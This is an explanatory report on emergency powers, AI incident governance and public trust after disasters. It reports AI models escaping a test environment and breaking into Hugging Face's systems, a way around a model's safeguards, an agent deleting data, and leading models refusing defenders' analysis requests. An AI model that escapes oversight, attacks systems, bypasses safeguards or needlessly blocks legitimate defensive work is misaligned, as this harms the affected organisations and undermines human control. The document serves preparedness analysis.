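A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing one over Iran that was declared in 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency sooner, but the president can veto the resolution, so ending one this way usually takes two thirds of both chambers. In 2019, Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border and then failed to override his veto. Courts can be a stronger check. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no power to do so.

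### What governments do with emergency powers after disasters

Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether stronger emergency powers save lives in disasters. They used up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and counted only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand. They compared deaths with the emergency powers in each country's constitution, adjusting for the number of people affected, income, population, form of government and other differences. More people died where the constitution gave the government more powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference.

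Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, but elite panic could produce the same pattern without any such plan. They also found no significant difference between governments that declared an emergency and governments that did not, and powers that nobody invoked can hardly have killed people directly. Generous emergency clauses may partly reflect something else about a country that leads to deaths in other ways, such as a tradition of unaccountable government. The study is therefore better evidence that extra powers fail to save lives than that they cause deaths.

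It also found that basic rights suffered more where governments could declare an emergency easily, and that autocracies restricted political freedoms the most. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and judged that 115 of them, about 13%, were unlawful under the country's own rules. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and in autocracies than in democracies.

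It is hard to tell whether a disaster changes a political system, because badly governed countries also prepare badly for disasters. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) gets around this by studying storms in island countries, since no government can influence when a storm arrives or how strong it is. The data cover 47 island countries from 1950 to 2020, and 35 of these countries had at least one storm. The main analysis leaves out very small islands and the two largest countries, Australia and Indonesia. The paper compares changes in each country's score on Polity2, a measure of democracy that runs from −10 to 10, after allowing for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes in each year and each country's long-term trend.

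In the year after a storm, the score fell by 0.69 points on average, or 3.45% of the scale. When storm strength was measured by wind speed, air pressure and distance travelled over land, the average fall was 4.25%. Because countries receive whole-number scores, these averages probably combine large falls in a few places with no change in most, rather than showing that a typical island becomes slightly less democratic after every storm.

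Rahman and colleagues explain the fall in the score as a kind of bargain. Survivors might rebel without relief, so the government provides it while taking more power, and people accept this because they need the help. Their main historical example is Rafael Trujillo, who had been president of the Dominican Republic for less than four weeks when a hurricane killed 2,000 people in 1930. He organised relief quickly and imposed martial law until 1934, by which time he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. The statistics fit this explanation but do not prove it, because they measure the fall in the score and not people's reasons for accepting it.

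Researchers at IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, reached a similar conclusion with broader data. They found that natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, particularly where the state is too weak to respond to public grievances. If the usual risk were 2% a year, a disaster would raise it to 3%. The researchers mainly blame emergency measures that are hard to reverse. Other studies have linked disasters to short-term rises in democracy scores, because a government's failures can strengthen the opposition and independent media. Whether democracy weakens or improves probably depends on how strong those groups were before the disaster.

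### Whether this applies to a rich democracy

A rich democracy would probably suffer less damage. Rahman and colleagues found that storms had no effect on democracy in the average coastal or landlocked country, and they note that even Hurricane Katrina had no significant effect on national politics in the United States. Japan did not become less democratic after the technological disaster at Fukushima. Its constitution has no general emergency clause, so the prime minister acted under a law on nuclear accidents. Voters removed his party from power at the next general election.

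But Rahman and colleagues chose islands because a storm can hit most of a small island at once, while a storm in a larger country leaves most people unaffected. An AI disaster that stopped payments or electricity throughout a large country would also affect most people at once. The finding about coastal countries is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because it may reflect the limited reach of storms rather than the strength of institutions.

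The COVID-19 pandemic is a better test, because it affected whole countries, including rich ones. In spring 2020, 99 governments declared states of emergency. Some suspended their parliaments or courts, but most rich democracies kept both working and eventually lifted their restrictions. The US national emergency lasted from March 2020 to April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution from Congress to end it. This suggests that rich democracies are more likely to keep emergency powers for too long than to become dictatorships.

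Two features of an AI disaster could make it worse than a pandemic in this respect. A government might suspect a foreign state or a domestic group, and the record of unlawful declarations suggests that governments behave worse when they fear political enemies than after a flood. The government could also justify surveillance or censorship as ways to find a hostile AI system, and outsiders could not easily check whether the system was still there. However, the bargain that Rahman and colleagues describe depends on the government controlling relief, and after an AI disaster the help people need most might be a software repair that only a company can provide.

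### China's plans for AI emergencies

China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its general emergency planning. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites the national emergency plan of February 2025 as evidence that the authorities now class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and epidemics.

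The text of the plan, printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), is less definite. It requires officials to monitor AI security along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual movements in financial markets, but its list of incident types omits AI, though it includes cybersecurity and data security failures. Officials would probably treat an AI disaster as one of these, and the Cyberspace Administration would then coordinate the response. If the AI system had helped someone release a virus, the health authorities would take charge instead.

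In China, the Communist Party's central leadership and the State Council (the cabinet) make the decisions in the gravest incidents and can set up a national command. Provincial leaders normally direct the response on the ground. Officials must decisively raise the response level for unfamiliar events that are unlikely but high-risk, which could easily describe an AI disaster. They can also requisition private property. Whoever started the response also ends it. An investigation team then reports on the gravest incidents to the leadership and, subject to the rules, to the public.

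This arrangement is fast because few people have to agree, but it has almost no outside check. The plan gives neither the legislature nor the courts a role in starting, reviewing or ending a response. China's constitution requires the legislature's standing committee to decide on a nationwide state of emergency, but officials can use the plan without declaring one. The plan also sensibly forbids officials to delay, falsify or conceal reports. But a local leader who expects punishment for an incident still has a reason to hide it, and the central command can't respond to incidents it doesn't hear about.

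China has more detailed guidance for generative AI. On 15 September 2025, a national standards committee adopted a guide for AI companies and the departments that respond to incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). The guide sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and sets out what to do before, during and after an incident. Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese AI rules still mainly address content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risks. They want regulators to require developers to define dangerous capabilities in advance, test for them, and commit to specific precautions if a model has them.

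The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports that China's new five-year plan calls for a risk management system that covers emergency response to AI. Early in 2026, Chinese regulators moved quickly to restrict OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies because it could misread instructions and delete important data. This shows that officials can restrict an AI system quickly in organisations the state controls, but removing one from millions of private computers would be much harder.

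### US emergency law and its gaps

Congress wrote none of the main US emergency statutes with AI in mind. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest models. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions, but only to deal with a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Communications Act lets the president close telecommunications facilities during a war or threat of war.

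The energy secretary can order emergency measures on the electricity grid after the president declares a grid security emergency. Each order lasts up to 15 days and can be renewed. The law covers malicious electronic attacks, but no court has decided whether an attack that an AI system carried out without human direction would count as malicious. It is also unclear how much disaster aid would be available. The Stafford Act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A software failure that caused no physical damage might qualify only as an "emergency", for which the government normally provides less aid.

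The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did not know whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI system had attacked them. Under these statutes, the cause would also affect which powers the president has. The president could use most of them after a foreign attack, but few would fit well after an accident with an American model. Presidents tend to stretch the law in such cases, and courts may allow it at the height of a crisis, but officials would lose time arguing about their authority.

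Warnings about these gaps came before 2026. Wasil, Smith and colleagues found in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks. They recommended an AI emergency response unit, a hotline with trained staff, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibilities between agencies.

A year later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, found many of the same problems. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), it says the government needs to get better at noticing new AI risks, changing policy quickly and containing incidents. The government's AI Action Plan covers parts of each, but doesn't specify which agencies would act or under what authority. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead on AI risks across the government, and wants officials to prepare contingency plans for faster action.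 It also recommends a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation isn't enough. CNAS opposes heavy regulation, so even some supporters of a light touch see a need for compulsory powers in reserve.

### The export controls of June 2026

The United States got an early test of improvised authority in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials with its ability to find and exploit software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he said his administration refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The government could have up to 30 days of access before a developer shared a model with other trusted partners.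 An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also said it could not be used to create a compulsory licence for AI models.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, on 9 June. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Mythos or Fable. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

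On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, including organisations that defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then, Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help design a scale for rating how serious such workarounds are. Lutnick said the decision was based on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

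The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its code or weights, as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, and the case was still pending when the controls ended.

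The government can fairly claim that this worked. It stopped access to a model it considered dangerous within days, got better safeguards and restored access in less than three weeks, all without a licensing law. A formal licensing process might have taken longer. The threat of controls may also have made other companies more cooperative. OpenAI said it had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. It opened the model to everyone on 9 July, after the two sides had discussed safeguards.

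However, the order was much broader than the problem. Officials were worried about foreign attackers, but American hospitals and banks lost the models too, as did security teams that could have used Mythos 5 for defence. Nobody outside could judge whether the order was proportionate, because the government had not published the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted. Anthropic also had an unusually poor relationship with the government, since the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in March. That does not show the order was political, but published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

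The controls had fewer limits than a formal state of emergency. The Commerce Department imposed them without a vote in Congress, set no public end date and decided for itself when the danger had passed. This is close to China's principle that whoever starts a response ends it. Anthropic wanted clearer rules. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press release on EIN Presswire, quotes the company as saying that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process" that is transparent and fair.

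The method also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A company that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off in an hour, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The controls also applied only to foreigners' use of the models, not to what a developer does in its own laboratory. In July, OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped during a test, and holding back a public release would not have prevented that.

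### Companies as emergency decision makers

Whatever its legal powers, a government cannot contain an AI incident without the company that made the model, because that company can switch the model off and employs most of the people who understand it. The attack on Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of automated actions, so whoever was already watching had to make the first decisions. Companies also have a reason to respond well, since they may lose customers if they handle an incident badly.

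Relying on companies can leave victims without help from the most capable models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, leading American models blocked many of their requests, because studying an attack looks much like preparing one. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own servers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expects governments to restrict open models, and told Kahn and Forlini that those governments would then have a duty to protect people: "Disarming people creates an obligation to defend them." Both have a point, but open models would also help attackers, and few governments could provide that protection today.

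The case against leaving the response to companies is that the company in charge may also be at fault, and would decide what to tell the public while facing lawsuits over the same events. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on the 21st. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the test system as "highly isolated", but Jake Williams, a security researcher, suspected that OpenAI's controls had failed. Outsiders could not settle the question without the company's records. CNAS adds that companies lack the commercial incentive and the security expertise to manage risks to a whole country. For example, a developer might keep a profitable model running because most of the harm would fall on people who are not its customers.

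A government can also depend on companies for the first warning. The government acted against Fable because of a finding by Amazon, which sells AI models and is a major investor in Anthropic. The finding appears to have been real, since Anthropic later strengthened its safeguards. But officials who cannot test such reports themselves could end up helping one company against another.

Earlier industrial disasters suggest a compromise in which the company does the technical work under a public official's direction. During the Deepwater Horizon spill, the US government considered pushing BP aside, but the Coast Guard admiral in charge pointed out that he had nobody to replace it with. At Fukushima, communication between the government and the operator, TEPCO, was so poor that a company executive told the plant's manager to stop pumping seawater into a reactor because the prime minister had not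 approved it. The manager pretended to obey and kept pumping. Three days later, the prime minister set up a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's offices so officials and engineers could work from the same information.

For AI, such a headquarters would work only if officials understood what the engineers told them. Wasil and colleagues suggest placing government auditors permanently inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. The auditors would then know the systems and staff before an emergency. They might also become too friendly with the company, as Japan's nuclear regulators did, so a government would need to rotate them.

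### Triggers, time limits and review

Most proposals for controlling emergency powers over AI would set the conditions in advance. Wasil and colleagues recommend specific triggers for each emergency plan, and Zhang and colleagues recommend thresholds based on a model's dangerous capabilities. For example, a law might let a minister suspend a model if two independent teams had shown that it could break into hospital networks. Developers would then know the rule before they released anything, and officials would find it harder to punish a company they disliked.

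Time limits make a government justify its emergency powers again at regular intervals. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed that the executive could act alone for a week or two, after which the legislature could extend the emergency for two months by a simple majority. Each further extension would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A small opposition could therefore end an emergency that had dragged on. It could also end one too early, while a hostile AI system was still active, but a government with good evidence should usually persuade most of its opponents.

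The main objection is that these checks slow down a response when hours matter. This is a serious problem for rules that require consent beforehand, since a parliament cannot debate while an AI system copies itself to new computers. The objection is much weaker against time limits and court review, which start after the order has taken effect and so do not delay it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrongly suspending a popular model causes 10 units of loss a day. A court that overturned the order within three days would limit the loss to 30 units, compared with 180 if the mistake lasted 18 days.

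Later review is less useful for the most drastic measures. Shutting down a national power grid, for example, could kill people within days, before any judge had heard the evidence. These measures need stricter conditions, set in advance, such as the agreement of several named officials who have practised the decision together. Bjørnskov and Voigt's results weaken the case for leaving governments unrestricted, because extra powers did not seem to save lives even in earthquakes and floods, where speed matters.

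A real disaster may not match any of the triggers that officials wrote down, and an attacker who knows a threshold can try to stay just below it. A law therefore also needs a general power for unforeseen cases, with a shorter time limit. Companies can also easily abandon voluntary thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve a collective problem. If that is right, only a government can make such a threshold binding on all companies at once.

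## How disasters change trust in government, experts and AI

An emergency order works only if people follow it. If a minister tells hospitals to disconnect an AI system, their managers have to believe that the danger is real, and if engineers announce a week later that the system is safe again, the managers have to believe that too. Nearly every large disaster raises or lowers people's trust in such messages.

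A disaster can also raise trust in one institution while lowering it in another. After a long payments failure, people might admire the president's response, blame the regulator for missing the danger, and despise the company that built the faulty AI system. They might still use the same company's chatbot every day because it has always worked for them. Surveys that ask only about "trust in AI" can't distinguish people's distrust of the company from their trust in its chatbot. It is therefore better to consider trust in governments, in scientists and regulators, in AI companies, and in AI systems separately.

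### Why trust often rises first and falls later

Support for leaders often jumps at the start of a crisis, which political scientists call the rally effect. In Gallup polls, President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% two weeks later, then fell to about 60% by January 2003. One explanation is patriotic feeling, and another is that opposition politicians stop criticising the government for a while, so voters hear less against it. If the second explanation is right, bitterly divided countries should have weaker rallies. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through the United States, Donald Trump's rating rose only from 44% to 49%.

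Blame comes later, once people learn what officials did or failed to do. In May 2020, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, had driven across England during lockdown. Researchers at University College London, who were already surveying about 40,000 adults about the pandemic, found that confidence in the government fell more in England than in Scotland and Wales, whose own governments were in charge of lockdown. The virus was the same in all three places, so people were reacting to the officials' behaviour and not just to the disaster.

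In a 1993 article, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He had asked 103 college students to rate how 45 invented news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear plant near their home. The bad events had much stronger effects than the good ones. Slovic explained that accidents are visible and specific, while years of safe operation produce no news. People also give more weight to bad news and find its sources more credible. Distrust then lasts because people avoid the institution and miss the good experiences that might change their minds.

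The only good event that raised trust substantially in Slovic's study was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to close the plant. This is discouraging for AI security institutes, most of which can't block a release. An institute that quietly persuades a developer to fix a dangerous model also has nothing to show the public.

Slovic's students rated imaginary events, and later research suggests his rule is too simple. In 2004, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon published a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect than good news overall, but people with firm opinions tended to interpret both to fit what they already believed. People who had not thought much about AI before a disaster would therefore be the most likely to change their minds after it.

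### Trust during and after COVID-19

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, lockdowns raised trust in government by 2%, according to a survey in 15 European countries summarized in *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy, 2024). Trust rose even though lockdowns were among the most intrusive measures European governments had taken in decades. But the survey took place in the first weeks, before people had lived with the restrictions for long.

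Trust in experts held up at first and then fell. The Pew Research Center found that 87% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020. This fell to 73% by October 2023 and rose to 76% a year later. Most of the fall was among Republicans. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in scientists rose from 14% to 38% between April 2020 and October 2023, while Democrats' confidence changed much less.

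Trust in doctors and hospitals fell further. In repeated online surveys of more than 440,000 Americans in total, the share who trusted them a lot dropped from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because "a lot" is a stricter standard than "a fair amount", but in both cases the loss lasted for years after the worst of the pandemic.

It is hard to tell how much of this COVID-19 caused, because there is no unaffected country to compare with and American politics was becoming more hostile anyway. Most Americans still trusted scientists in 2024. An AI disaster might follow the same partisan pattern if one party defended the experts and the other attacked them.

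### People who live through epidemics when young

Earlier epidemics hit different countries in different years, which makes their effects easier to isolate. Eichengreen and colleagues combined Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries from 2006 to 2018 with records of 47 epidemics and pandemics since 1970. They focused on people who were 18 to 25 during an epidemic, because psychologists think political attitudes form at this age. They compared these people with others in the same country, adjusting for age, year of birth, income and other differences.

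For each person, they calculated the average share of the population affected by epidemics each year while that person was aged 18 to 25. Compared with no exposure, the highest exposure (3.2%) reduced the chance of having confidence in the national government by 5.1 percentage points, of approving of the national leader by 6.2 points, and of believing that elections are honest by 7.2 points. These are substantial losses, since only about half of all respondents answered each question positively. The effects were up to four times larger among people aged 26 to 35 and took about two decades to fade.

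Most epidemics would have much smaller effects. Confidence in the government falls by about 1.6 points for each percentage point of average exposure over the eight years. An epidemic that affected 1% of a country in just one of those years would give an average exposure of 0.125% and a fall of only 0.2 points. A disaster that affected everyone for a year would give an average of 12.5% and a fall of 20 points, but the second estimate is unreliable because 12.5% is almost four times the highest exposure in the data.

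The loss of trust was also selective. Epidemics reduced young people's confidence in the health system, but not their trust in other people or in most institutions outside politics. In a companion study, Eichengreen and colleagues found that epidemics also lowered trust in scientists, which they attribute to inconsistent scientific communication. People who had lost political trust were less likely to vote and more likely to sign petitions and join peaceful demonstrations, which depend less on politicians.

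The effect was more than twice as large for people who had lived through an epidemic under a weak government, meaning one with little unity, legislative strength or popular support. There are no international records of how governments responded to past epidemics, so the researchers looked at COVID-19 instead and found that weak governments responded more slowly. This supports the idea that people were reacting to poor performance. However, people exposed to epidemics when young also later had lower incomes and were less likely to have jobs, so some of their distrust may have come from economic hardship.

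An AI disaster could damage trust in government because most governments have little capacity to respond to one. People who were in their early twenties when officials failed to restart a payments system might still distrust officials in their forties. This prediction assumes that people react to a software disaster as they do to disease, which nobody has tested.

### Disasters that raise trust

Trust in government can rise after a disaster if the government responds competently. Eichengreen and colleagues cite a study of the 2013 to 2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It found that trust in the central government and police rose more in regions with more Ebola, and that the increase was larger where the government had responded well. Sierra Leone, Liberia and Guinea were among the poorest countries in the world, so a government does not need to be rich to gain trust from a disaster.

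Gratitude for a good disaster response doesn't last very long, however. When the Elbe flooded eastern Germany in August 2002, the federal government quickly sent soldiers and money. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that this raised the governing Social Democrats' vote share in the flooded areas by 7 percentage points in the election a month later. About a quarter of the gain remained in 2005, and none in 2009. Votes are not the same as trust, but they are harder to fake than survey answers. The gain from the flood response disappeared within seven years, while the damage from epidemics lasted about twenty, which fits Slovic's argument. The comparison is loose because the German study followed voters of all ages.

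After an AI disaster, people might be grateful to someone other than the government. For example, if a company's engineers restored the payments system, trust in the company could rise, even if its own model had caused the failure.

### A model of trust and AI controversies

Distrust can also make the next disaster worse. LSE's *The political scar of epidemics* describes a vicious circle in which low trust lets an epidemic spread, and the spread lowers trust further. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) gives a mathematical model of a related loop between controversies about AI and public trust in the AI systems that governments use to make decisions, such as who receives benefits.

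The first rule updates trust:

T(t+1) = A W T(t) + (I − A) T₁ + B S(t)

The second updates controversy:

S(t+1) = μ + Σ γ^(t−i) × (α T(i) + β S(i)), summed over every step i from 0 to t.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- T(t) lists each person's trust at step t, on a scale from 0 to 2, and T₁ lists the trust each person starts with and tends to return to.
- S(t) lists how intense each person thinks the controversy about AI is.
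- A holds each person's openness to influence, between 0 and 1, and W holds the weight each person gives to everyone else's opinion. I is the identity matrix, so I − A is the pull of a person's original opinion.
- B holds each person's reaction to controversy. It is negative, because controversy lowers trust.
- μ is the level of controversy that arises without any particular cause.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is how much of the past people still remember after each step.
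- β is how strongly one controversy leads to another, for example because journalists start looking for similar cases.
- α is how strongly trust itself feeds controversy.

An example is easier to follow if everyone is identical, so that each symbol becomes a single number. Let openness to influence be 0.6, original trust 1.25, the reaction to controversy −0.2, μ 0.08, γ 0.5, β 0.4 and α 0.01. The reaction is stronger than in Lai and colleagues' simulations, to make the changes easier to see. The rules then simplify to

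T(t+1) = 0.6 T(t) + 0.5 − 0.2 S(t)

S(t+1) = 0.04 + 0.9 S(t) + 0.01 T(t).

If trust is 1 and controversy is 0.5, neither changes. If a disaster then raises controversy to 1.5, trust falls to 0.80 after one step, 0.70 after two and 0.65 after four. It keeps falling, although nothing else has gone wrong, because people still remember the disaster and influence one another. Trust then recovers to 0.78 after ten steps and 0.93 after twenty.

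Whether trust recovers depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix built from A, W, B, α, β and γ. In the long run, the remaining damage is multiplied at each step by the size of the largest eigenvalue. Trust recovers if this is below 1, and in the example it is 0.89. In the simulations, the boundary between recovery and no recovery is close to the point where γ + β equals 1. If β rises from 0.4 to 0.55, the largest eigenvalue in the example becomes 1.05, and the same disaster pushes trust below zero, the bottom of the scale, by the tenth step. But with these values controversy would keep growing even without a disaster, so the disaster is not the reason the society in this model cannot recover.

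The level of trust is therefore a poor guide to resilience. Original trust does not affect the eigenvalues, so a trusting country may return to its usual level of trust more slowly than a sceptical one, or not at all. A campaign that only raised trust beforehand would not change the speed of recovery. Keeping one controversy from setting off others would help more.

The model's main weakness is the sign of α. Lai and colleagues assume that more trust leads to more controversy, because people pay more attention to systems they rely on and are more shocked when those systems fail. The vicious circle in the LSE article requires the opposite sign, because lost trust creates new problems. Reversing the sign gives a different model in which collapse is more likely. In the example, trust would stop recovering if each point of lost trust added 0.2 points of controversy.

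Lai and colleagues chose the model's values themselves rather than fitting them to data. They simulated groups of five or ten people and did not specify how long a time step lasts. The equations are linear, so trust has no built-in lower limit and no single shock can tip a society into a new state. The model is useful for working out what a theory of trust implies, but it cannot predict how long recovery would take after a real disaster.

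### How one failure affects trust in other AI systems

People tend to generalise more from an AI system's mistake than from a person's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose hours of home care were cut from 56 to 32 a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

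On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. A similar experiment with 300 people, chosen to match the US population, gave 4.81 and 4.30, and one with 202 people from technical fields gave 5.30 and 4.78. Each gap was about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Neither technical experience nor, in a later experiment, a good score on a 16-question quiz about AI seemed to protect people from the effect.

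Longoni and colleagues think the reason is that people see algorithms as much alike. When they told participants that different contractors had built the states' algorithms and that these had little in common, the gap almost disappeared, with averages of 4.64 and 4.45. It also disappeared when a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help. This suggests that telling people that other AI systems differ from the one that failed, or that a person makes the final decision, could limit the loss of trust after an AI disaster. Either claim could mislead, because many AI products run on the same few models and a human supervisor who approves hundreds of decisions an hour is not really checking them.

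Distrust of an algorithm can also spread to the institution that uses it. In one experiment, participants read about a police department's failure to prevent child abuse, then rated their trust in a police department in another state. Their average trust was 2.52 when both departments used an algorithm and 4.02 when both relied on a person. Their expectation of another failure explained only about 0.36 points of this very large difference. Much of the rest may be dislike of police algorithms, which participants could have felt without reading about any failure.

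A later study, published in 2024 by Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis, found a similar pattern for immoral behaviour. It consisted of two experiments with about 1,400 participants in total. In the first, an immoral act by a chatbot or a human assistant damaged opinions of other AIs and other humans about equally. In the second, which gave the wrongdoer a name, the damage spread only to other AIs. The first experiment is a reason to doubt that people always generalise more about AI than about humans.

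Other research found that people can be more forgiving of algorithms than of people. According to studies that Longoni and colleagues cite, a harmful mistake damages a brand less if an algorithm made it, and discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. People also keep relying on an algorithm after a mistake if they think it can learn. These findings are compatible with the Arkansas experiment, because people can blame a machine less for one mistake and still expect more mistakes. After a disaster, the public might blame the company's managers and still want similar systems switched off.

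All of these experiments used short descriptions of limited failures, and participants answered immediately. None shows whether distrust survives a month of using AI without problems. A real disaster would be more frightening and stay in the news longer, so its effect on trust might be larger.

### Attitudes to AI in late 2026

An AI disaster would hit a public that is already worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, and the poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

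Americans want the government to control AI but have little confidence in the people who would do it. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. A president who had to order an AI shutdown would start with less goodwill than Bush had in 2001.

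Navigator Research's August survey report, *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), found that people disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence over politicians. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reports that people trusted the makers of AI even less than AI itself.

Opinion of the technology is more evenly split. In early October, 46% of Americans had a favourable view of AI and 45% an unfavourable one, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). A month earlier, the figures were 42% and 51%. Part of this change could be sampling error. Someone can like AI and still think it is developing too fast, so the result is consistent with AP-NORC's. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop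 it.

None of these results isolates the effect of the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that some researchers called it a warning shot. Ordinary people may have paid less attention, because the attack did not interrupt anything they use. Navigator's figures improved between September and October, which suggests that any damage the incident did to opinion of AI was no longer growing.

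### Trust and dependence

People often keep using what they distrust. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that American adults had an overwhelmingly negative view of AI in a June 2026 Pew poll, although they were using it more than ever. In Navigator Research's October survey, more people used AI every week than had a favourable view of it. People can depend on something without trusting it, because dependence means only that doing without it would be hard.

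Many Americans lost confidence in banks after the 2008 financial crisis but kept using them. The share with a lot of confidence in banks fell from 41% in 2007 to 22% in 2009, according to Gallup. About 8% of households had no bank account in 2009, and the share was much the same in 2011. People still needed somewhere to receive their wages, and deposit insurance meant that they did not have to trust a bank to keep their money safe.

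An AI disaster could make a country rely more on AI. If attackers use AI to find flaws in thousands of systems, engineers may need AI to repair them quickly enough. Hugging Face used an AI model to analyse the attack on its systems. Americans told Navigator Research that they hoped AI would help stop cyberattacks, but they also worried about its threat to safety and security. A government might also fear falling behind a rival if it gave up AI during the recovery.

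The cause of the disaster would probably affect how people saw AI afterwards. If criminals or a foreign state had used AI in an attack, it would look like a weapon that the defenders also need. If people had lost control of an AI system, using more AI would look reckless to many people, and the replacement system might have the same flaw. But officials could still decide they had no alternative, particularly if hospitals and banks had already dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

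Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that the loss of skills and legitimacy outlasts a failed AI system. An agency that switches the system off may no longer have people with the judgement to replace it. His best-documented case is the Dutch tax authority, which from 2013 to 2019 used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The algorithm was no longer in use by then, but in 2021 the government had still compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims.

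Even so, the prime minister's party won the most seats in the Dutch election two months after the cabinet resigned, and he stayed in office. Frimpong's evidence therefore shows lasting harm to the victims more clearly than a lasting loss of public trust. The families also depended on the tax agency, because they could not take their tax affairs to another one.

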